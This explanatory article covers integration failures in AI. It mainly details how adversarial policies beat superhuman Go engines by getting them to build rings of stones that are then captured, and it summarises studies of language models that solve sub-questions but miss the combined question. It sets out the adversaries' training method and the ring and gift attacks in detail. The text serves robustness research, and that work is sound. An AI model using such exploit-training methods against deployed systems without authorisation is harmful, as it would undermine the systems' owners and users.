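# AI systems that master subproblems but fail to integrate them

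## What does it mean to master the parts but not the whole?

Some machine-learning systems handle every part of a problem well and still get the problem wrong. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. KataGo, a free Go program released by David Wu in 2019, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captures.

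A human would save the ring. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a commentary from one of the research groups behind the attack, follows a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by the ninth move. Until move 189, it could still have rescued the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo, as saying of the encirclement, "As a human, it would be quite easy to spot."

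Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make related errors that are easier to analyze because the parts are questions that can be asked separately. A component task is a subproblem that can be posed and scored on its own. A composite task requires combining several component tasks. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, wrote 260 composite questions about everyday chores, each with its two components. One describes a garage with a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical things. The answer is five. The first component is to identify which tools are electrical. The second is to add up the drill, cords and leaf blower after the question has named them.

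An integration failure is an error on a task whose parts the system solves when given them separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a clear example. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, correctly answered all 20 first steps and all 20 second steps in a set of two-step factual questions, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, or 14 with a different wording. The typical mistake of the small models in this test was to stop after the first step, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

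### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

A player normally may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, so the opponent can play there only as the final, capturing move. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because neither eye can ever be the last liberty. But an eye is false if the stones around it belong to parts of the group that connect only through the eye, since the owner may have to fill it to save one of those parts.

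In Go, a player can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the points around it. In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. He thinks KataGo's network relies on patterns like this. Such a pattern is a local rule, a learned procedure that uses nearby or partial information and is right in most cases seen in training.

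The rule fails for a cyclic group, which connects back to itself in a large ring around enemy stones. For example, two arcs of stones might meet at two eyes, both false under the rule. Each arc touches both eyes, so the opponent cannot fill either one, because both arcs would still have the other as a liberty. The group therefore lives. Go players call this shape the two-headed dragon, and Wu says that people also misjudge it at first but learn the idea quickly once it is explained.

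Whether the arcs meet again on the far side is a global property, meaning that it depends on the whole input and can't be determined from any small region of it. Someone who could see only one eye and the eight points around it couldn't tell the two-headed dragon from a group that is about to die.

### How the two kinds of system work

KataGo and language models are both neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the settings of that arithmetic until the outputs are good. They differ in how information moves from one place to another.

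KataGo's convolutional network keeps a set of numbers for each point on the board, and each convolutional layer recomputes them from the numbers at that point and its close neighbours. With the usual three-by-three window, information travels one point per layer, so it needs 18 layers to cross the board. KataGo builds on the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which, according to Wu, had only layers of this kind. Wu added steps that gather information from the whole board at once, and the network became much stronger.

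The network takes in a position and outputs mainly a set of plausible next moves and an estimate of who will win. The program then looks ahead using tree search. It tries the promising moves, then the replies to them, and so on, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and revises its first estimate. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its number of visits. The network is trained through self-play, in which the program plays against itself with the search running. Search makes the program stronger than the network alone, and the network learns to predict what this stronger player did and which side won. The cycle then repeats with the improved network.

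Nearly all current language models use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a set of numbers for each. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw directly on any other, however distant, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. (In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.) The last sentence of a book can therefore draw on the first in one step, as long as both fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the transformer can take in at once.

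Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing, so it can build on steps it has already written. A model that has just written "Hamlet's country is Denmark" has only the second step left to do.

### Compounding error and the integration shortfall

A system can do badly on long tasks even if it has no trouble integrating the steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The system will then complete the task about 82% of the time (0.99^20), and the 1% error rate per step accounts for all the failures. Compounding error is the fall in overall success that small, independent errors at each step would produce by themselves. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives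 the general formula for accuracy after n steps as exp(−λn), where λ is larger when the steps are more error-prone.

Any claim of an integration failure has to allow for this first. The integration shortfall does so by subtraction:

shortfall = (product of the component success rates) − (success rate on the composite task)

Two components at 95% each predict 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the system scores 74% on the composite, the shortfall is about 16 points. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, used this baseline for pairs of school word problems in which the answer to the first is a quantity in the second. In one pair the model works out that there are six female unicorns in Scotland, and six is then the size in cubic inches of Peter's locker, from which it must find the size of Timothy's. (They subtract in the opposite order, so a deficit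 shows up in their figures as a negative number.)

Real results can look much like the invented ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 93.9% on the commonsense halves of the AgentCoMa questions and 96.1% on the arithmetic halves. It scored 73.3% on the combined questions, 16.9 points below the product of those two scores, 90.2%.

A system's success rate on the whole task can be higher or lower than the product of its success rates on the parts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the product is an accurate prediction. Each component must succeed as often inside the composite as it does alone, and the successes must be independent, but neither condition is safe to assume.

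Errors on two components are not independent when the same questions are hard for both. If two components at 95% fail on exactly the same questions, the system gets both right 95% of the time. If they never fail together, it gets both right 90% of the time. Overlap alone therefore cannot bring the combined score below 90%, and a score of 74% needs another explanation. With two components at 60%, independence would give a combined score of 36%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on the overlap, so overlap alone could explain a shortfall of ten points. The most convincing evidence of failed integration therefore comes from systems that are nearly perfect on the parts.

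The other assumption can fail in either direction. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models got the first word problem wrong only because a second one followed it in the prompt. The shortfall includes these errors, even though the model failed before it had to combine anything. Performance on a component can also improve when it is part of a larger question. Zhang and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answering a squaring question correctly 38% of the time and a question that asked for a sum and then its square 50% of the time. That is a single example, so it is weak evidence, but the untrained people who took the AgentCoMa test showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. They scored 84.4% and 89.4% on the components, which predicts 75.5% on the combined questions, but they scored 82.8%. The comparison is loose because different people answered the parts and the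 whole of any given question, but it shows no sign of the drop seen in the models.

The way tests count success can also make a model seem to have an integration problem when it has none. Many tests mark a problem as solved if any one of several attempts is right. If a model solves each of two components half the time and gets four tries, it will solve each component at least once about 94% of the time, which predicts 88% for the pair. But the composite needs both answers right in the same attempt, which happens a quarter of the time, so the model solves it within four tries only 68% of the time. The scoring method alone produces this 20-point shortfall. Liu and colleagues show that the same bias arises for any number of tries above one, as long as the model sometimes fails.

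Checking each question separately avoids the product. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) does this and finds that models miss up to 18% of two-step questions after answering both sub-questions correctly. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues had a strong model break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate results. They then gave six other models each intermediate result as a separate question, and also the full problem with no help, with the list of steps, and with the steps and their answers. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems were ones where it could solve every part but never the whole, even with help, or 24% to 37% after removing apparent grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both parts in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b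 solved it in six of eight attempts.

That is a very clear case of integration failure, but the percentages are not a general failure rate. The researchers deliberately picked problems that an earlier version of Qwen3-8B had failed to solve as a whole, even though it had solved the parts. They also could not separately test the last step, which turns the intermediate results into the final answer, because the question would have given the answer away. In some of these problems, the last step may simply be hard.

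### Superhuman or merely reliable

"Mastering the parts" means something different in the two cases. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, yet their adversary still beat it at that setting. These results come from whole games and include no separate scores for counting liberties or tracing a chain of stones, so there are no part scores to multiply together and compare with performance on the whole. Still, KataGo plays so well everywhere else that it is fairly safe to infer it has mastered the parts. The failure also needs an opponent who steers the game toward it, since large rings hardly ever come up in normal play.

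The language models in these experiments are reliable on the parts but not superhuman. Llama's scores of 94% and 96% are higher than those of the untrained volunteers, but the questions test ordinary knowledge, such as whether a leaf blower is electrical. The errors, however, turn up on plain questions about garages and groceries, so nobody had to train an adversary to find them. On an older set of problems in which both steps are arithmetic, Alazraki and colleagues found an average gap of less than one point. Most of the models in these studies are also small or more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best systems of late 2026 would do on the same questions.

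## How does a circular group defeat a superhuman Go engine?

By late 2022, Go players had been using KataGo for three years to practice and to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody in that time had exploited its weakness with circular groups. They discovered the weakness themselves only by training a second program to find whatever mistakes KataGo might make.

Researchers call a program like this an adversarial policy, or the adversary for short, and its opponent the victim.

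### Training against a single opponent

During a game, the adversary places stones or passes like any other player. It can also show KataGo's network any position and see how likely the network is to choose each move, but it can't see the settings inside the network. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the same work, points out that an attacker can sample moves like this from any publicly available Go program. KataGo stays fixed throughout, so it can't learn from its losses.

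The adversary is trained much like KataGo, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The search needs a change as well. A program that plays itself can use its own network to predict the replies. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network for that. Whenever KataGo is to move in an imagined line of play, the search draws a reply at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. When the adversary is to move, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

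V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after c, and P(c) is how promising the adversary's network rates the move at first sight. N is the number of positions examined so far beyond the current one, and n(c) is how many of them came after c. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried, and the constant α sets the balance. (The adversary's averages and counts skip positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over.)

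The adversary's search chooses moves by much the same formula as KataGo's own search. The main difference is that it looks for moves that hold up against KataGo's replies rather than against good play. It therefore rates a terrible move with an obvious refutation as good if KataGo never plays the refutation.

This model of KataGo is crude because it predicts what the network would play without search. A faithful model would run KataGo's full search at every simulated turn, which multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues built that version too, but it required too much compute to use against opponents that search deeply.

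The adversary's network starts from random settings and would learn slowly if it lost every game to a superhuman opponent. KataGo's developers publish versions of its network from all stages of training, so the researchers first matched the adversary against a very early version playing without search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. After it reached the strongest network, they raised that network's search visits in steps up to 131,072 and required a 75% win rate before most steps.

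Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics card common in AI research at the time. The researchers estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. It played only about a million training games to KataGo's 57 million, but the games near the end were slow because KataGo was searching so much. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network is also much smaller than KataGo's and needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

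### The pass trick

The first adversary relied on passing instead of building rings. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. This adversary secured one corner, left a few stray stones in the large area KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo, playing without search, then passed as well.

Two people would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. The computer rules in these games removed only stones that were provably dead, and counted an empty area for a player only if it touched no stones of the other colour. The stray stones stayed on the board, so most of KataGo's territory scored nothing. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. On average, its network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points, but one move later it lost by 86.

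Gleave and colleagues report that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, since it affects play only under computer rules. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had set it to use them, so it was making a mistake. The researchers easily fixed this by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched KataGo was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

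They then trained a new adversary against the patched version. Of the weaknesses it found, only the ring proved effective against search. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from every stage of training and found no consistent strategy in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups that had almost run out of liberties, in positions full of small threats. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the attack almost never worked when the engine searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps the adversary was mostly making rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when its traps began to take effect more moves ahead.

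### A game, step by step

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, annotated a typical game for FAR AI. KataGo plays black, and the adversary, playing white, makes poor moves from the start. At move 20, the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves white stones there unanswered.

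KataGo surrounds the small white group, and the surrounding stones join into a closed ring. At move 74, the adversary starts using its "dead" stones to surround the ring in turn. By move 189, the ring can't escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has lost too much to recover.

The results tend to be lopsided. Of the ten games FAR AI shows against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to get the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the attack fails.

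KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of such a game, then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games, it swings wildly between winning and losing before it settles. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less extreme, even though its network is much smaller and plays far worse Go.

The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, partly because its search assumed that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group. But most of these were moves any player with a big lead might make to finish off a game, so they are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

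### How much search helps

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional. The adversary did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so the patch didn't create the weakness. The two highest settings were tested with only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at either one could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, the adversary clearly wins most games even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

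More search could reduce the adversary's wins just by making KataGo less likely to form rings, without improving its judgement of them. To test whether search also improves that judgement, the expert picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary, each of which was its last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with about 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight.

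Search helps KataGo judge rings, but further training lets the adversary offset some of that benefit. In 25 games that an adversary won against lower-search opponents, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, so looking two moves further takes much more computation. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it examine a billion positions in each, but it chose a losing move all five times.

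### Losing to beginners

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played the ring-building adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Relations like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. They rule out the dullest explanation of the result, which is that the researchers had simply trained a better Go player than KataGo. A better player would have beaten the amateurs too. (In these games the adversary's search still assumed that its opponent would reply like KataGo, which can't have helped it. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference.)

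Strange play alone isn't enough to beat KataGo when it searches. Wang and colleagues tested simple scripts that played random moves, filled the edges of the board, moved in a spiral, or mirrored KataGo's moves. The best of them, which played along the edges, won 45% of its games as white against the original KataGo without search. None did well when KataGo examined even four positions per move.

Non-transitivity also limits how well ratings predict results. Rating systems such as Elo, which is used in both Go and chess, give each player one number and predict results from the difference. They work well if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. KataGo's rating predicts its results well against people and programs that play ordinary Go, but a prediction based on that rating would have given the adversary practically no chance.

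### Is it one engine's quirk?

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs built on AlphaZero's methods. They ran both programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

In an online discussion of the work, one commenter argued from these low figures that the problem was specific to one program. The drop from 97% to 6% made this a reasonable objection. One of the researchers replied that the adversary had won those games with the same ring attack. Although the adversary lost to a weak amateur, a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be rated among the best 250 in the world.

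KataGo's creator, Wu, had also tried test positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported that all three "very massively misevaluate" them, just as KataGo did. He thought the adversary's win rates against other programs were lower mainly because it had trained against KataGo and not against them. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played the other programs. The commenter withdrew the objection.

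Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up, which was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and even nine handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. A professional given nine stones would beat any human or machine virtually every time.

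Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Against KataGo, he had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill in a missing part of the ring, which helped complete a group whose danger KataGo then misjudged. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Throughout the game, Pelrine also had to hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

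Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with ring attacks, so the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on some accident in KataGo's settings. It doesn't depend on the convolutional design of these engines either, because a transformer-based engine that FAR AI trained also loses to it. But all of these engines learned as AlphaZero did, through self-play with search, so these results are weak evidence about programs that learn Go another way.

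Go engines had shared blind spots before. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone at the far side. Beginners learn this early, but many engines misread it even with thousands of visits. Wu dealt with ladders by adding hand-written code that solves them and passes the result to KataGo's network. That kind of repair requires knowing about the weakness first. The ring was harder to fix even after the researchers had found it. FAR AI could still beat a December 2023 version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for a year.

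KataGo's other failures don't all have the same form. Wang and colleagues built an artificial position in which Black can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two black groups, Black connects them; otherwise, Black connects any other two. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers think this is because Black has to follow the rule for many moves without a mistake. If they are right, this failure is closer to compounding error than to misjudging a circular group.

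### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

The claim that the 2022 version of KataGo was superhuman rests on a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and Wang and colleagues linked it to KataGo through games between programs. They estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human. This estimate assumes that strength is transitive, which the adversary shows isn't always true, so a match against a person is a useful, more direct check.

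In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat a newer version of KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The head start was worth roughly one extra move at the start of the game, according to Lantz's *go lives*, and about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

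Circular groups seem to have played no part, since neither report mentions one and both describe a plan of avoiding fights and protecting the head start. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Go engines used to misplay some of its variations, and Wu had added many of them to KataGo's training. But according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose it because it fills a lot of the board early and leaves less room to catch up. The third game was mostly a quiet contest for territory.

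The scores also make a captured ring unlikely. Shin began the second game about 17 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead. In the third, he began 18.5 points ahead, according to 观察者网, and finished 11.5 ahead. KataGo reduced his lead in both games. If Shin had captured a large ring, he would probably have won by far more.

The match supports the claim that KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go. The best human player needed a head start, with a tight time limit on the machine. 观察者网 reports that people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done it years earlier without a head start.

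## Why do Go engines misjudge circular groups, and has the fault been fixed?

In an online discussion of the ring attack in early 2023, Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network has learned a way of counting liberties that works on ordinary groups but not on rings, and that rings are too rare in training for it to learn a better one. Wu and two research teams have since tried to reduce the problem by adding rings to the training games, training against the adversary itself, or changing the design of the network. Each attempt removes one suspected cause, so the results are also evidence about why the fault exists.

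### Passing a count from stone to stone

A group that spreads across the board may have liberties far apart, and the network has to combine them. A convolutional layer can move information only one point at a time. Wu compares this to a game of telephone and suspects that the network relays running totals along the group. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from its neighbour to the east and has an empty point directly to its north would pass a total of four to its neighbour to the west. Other totals would travel east in the same way.

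This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree, because the count from each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, a total can travel back around to where it started. The total is just a number and doesn't show which liberties it already includes, so the network adds them again.

A made-up example, which doesn't come from measurements of KataGo, shows how fast the error grows. Number the stones of a group in clockwise order, and let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. If totals travel clockwise and start at zero, the total at stone i after t layers is

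c(i, t) = ℓ(i) + c(i − 1, t − 1)

Suppose a ring of 12 stones has four liberties, and each liberty touches only one stone. After 12 layers every stone has a total of four, which is correct, but the total rises to eight after 24 layers and 12 after 36. If the same stones form an open chain, the first stone has no neighbour behind it, so the last stone's total reaches four by the twelfth layer and stays there.

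Stopping the relay after 12 layers would give the right answer for this ring, but it would cut the count short in longer chains. A correct method has to track which liberties it has already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to trace connected points and forget to mark the ones they have visited. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in the training games.

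Double counting liberties would explain why KataGo leaves its ring undefended. A player can usually leave a large group with 12 liberties alone, but one with four may need defending soon.

According to Wang and colleagues, hand-written code already gives KataGo's network the liberty counts, because Go engines occasionally failed to notice that a very large group was about to die. This is evidence against the most literal version of the relay explanation, since the network doesn't need to work out a number it receives as input. But the outcome of a fight also depends on eyes, on liberties that both sides share, and on points that a player can fill only after some preparation. If the network adds up any of these by relay, it could make the same mistake.

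### Breaking the ring

The best evidence that rings cause the error comes from edited positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and used a crosscut to break the ring while still preventing the inner group from connecting to stones of its own colour outside. In a crosscut, two black and two white stones alternate around a two-by-two square, so stones of the same colour touch only diagonally. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a closed ring and judged the others correctly. This was true whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

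Another participant had doubted that the ring fully explained the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu took this as support for his view, reasoning that if the engine handles interior liberties everywhere except in large rings, the ring must be the cause.

Wang and colleagues made a stricter comparison using minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small detail that changes the global property being tested, here whether the ring closes. For one pair, they took a position from a real game against KataGo and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter the best moves, any group's liberties, or whether any group would live or die. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

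These edits show that closing the ring triggers the error, but they can't show that the network is counting liberties in laps, because any other procedure that fails on rings would produce the same pattern. Wu said at the time that he had no direct evidence for the counting procedure. He was more than 70% confident in a broader claim, that the main reason is the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data.

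Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing. A relay that passes only between touching stones does not easily explain this, because it would stop at the gap. One guess is that the network treats stones as connected when the opponent cannot separate them, which would be sensible in ordinary play.

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable one appears only every few years. A counting method that fails only on such rings is right in more than 99.9% of games, so training does little to correct it.

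In an interview with the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form in March 2026, Wu instead emphasized the rule of thumb for false eyes, which fails on the two-headed dragon. Both accounts describe a local rule that fails when a group closes on itself, but they predict opposite mistakes. Double counting makes a ring look safer than it is, while the eye rule makes a living ring look dead. KataGo loses to the adversary because it rates a doomed ring as safe, so the eye rule can't explain those losses by itself, though engines may well make both mistakes.

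### Adding rings to the training games

If KataGo misjudges rings only because it has trained on so few, training it on more should help. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. He took these positions from the adversary's games and, as Wang and colleagues report, spent hours adding versions by hand in which the same group had a different number of liberties or of eyes that look false but are real. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

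Within two months, the network's evaluations of many ring positions had changed greatly. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move, and won about 6% of games when KataGo didn't search at all. A very small amount of relevant data had stopped the known attack, which is strong evidence that the rarity of ring positions was part of the problem.

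Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, using another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of the corner. As the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo, its win rate against the old one fell from 97% to 56%.

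Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Their first new ring-building adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the adversary's games to the training data in February 2024, and by May its win rate had dropped to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring, and it won 75% of its games.

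Each adversary in the table trained against the KataGo version shown or against earlier versions with the same kind of ring training. The compute column includes the compute used for the earlier adversaries that each one was built on.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
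| December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

The adversaries differ in how long and how well they trained, so their rising win rates don't mean that ring training made KataGo worse. The last one also did better than its predecessor against the December network when KataGo searched deeply, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27%. But the results show that a new attack still didn't take much compute after more than a year of ring training. Wang and colleagues had guessed from their training curve that a win rate above 90% against the May 2023 network might take around 10,000 GPU-days. The adversary that won 75% against the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days beyond those used to train the adversary it started from.

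In another online discussion, prompted by FAR AI's summary of this work, *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why the examples cover so few of the possible positions. Rings vary in size and in whether they have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be racing to capture another group outside it. Each group can have a different number of liberties. These details can combine in an enormous number of ways, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo gets wrong.

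Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but they come up often in KataGo's self-play. The lessons from them don't carry over well enough to rings, which complicates the explanation that rings are simply too rare in training. A few hundred thousand extra ring games can teach KataGo to judge the rings in those games and similar ones, while a person who understands why one ring is in danger can usually recognize the same danger in another.

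### The gift attack

One of the new adversaries found a weakness unrelated to circular groups. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute. In these games, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. But Go's superko rule, which bars recreating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture here, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

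KataGo had trained with this rule, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions stayed the same when he switched to a different version of the superko rule. He suspects that the network overgeneralizes. The same shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the rule almost never affects who wins.

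In the gift attack, the engine misses a fact in the game's history rather than one on the far side of the board. The mistake is otherwise similar, in that the engine relies on a familiar pattern that is wrong in a rare case. This fault is easier to repair because the damage comes only two or three moves later, so a modest search can find it. After the February 2024 additions to the training data, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

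### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's ring training used a small set of hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried training much more heavily on rings. They started with the original 2022 network and trained it on games that were 18% against the ring-building adversary and the rest self-play. Then they trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times.

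The network quickly learned to beat each new adversary, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the final adversary, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed mainly in where the ring was and in the group inside it, which was sometimes very large and sometimes a tiny diamond. A person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

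Rings were no longer rare in this training, so a shortage of them can't explain the result, though a lack of variety still might. Each round showed the network many examples of the kind of rings that one adversary tended to make, and there were only nine rounds because finding attacks took so much compute. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the defences.

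The researchers also tested the final network against two adversaries that had never played its earlier versions. One was trained from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It still learned a ring attack, and won 81% of games when the defended network used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The other adversary won 91% and 5%. More search made the defended network much harder to beat, at least for adversaries that hadn't followed its training from the start. The defense may have weakened its ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

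The first of these two attacks relies on a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points between them, the owner can stay connected by playing on the other, which is a good reply in nearly every game. The adversary gets the network to build a ring with several bamboo joints, surrounds it, and threatens to cut one of them. The network connects as usual, which uses up a liberty the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The network could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones nearby. Whether the usual reply is safe depends on the liberties of the whole ring, which can't be determined from the joint alone.

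### A network without convolutions

The other half of Wu's hypothesis concerns convolution, which relays information across the board in steps. A transformer's attention connects distant points directly, but Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help.

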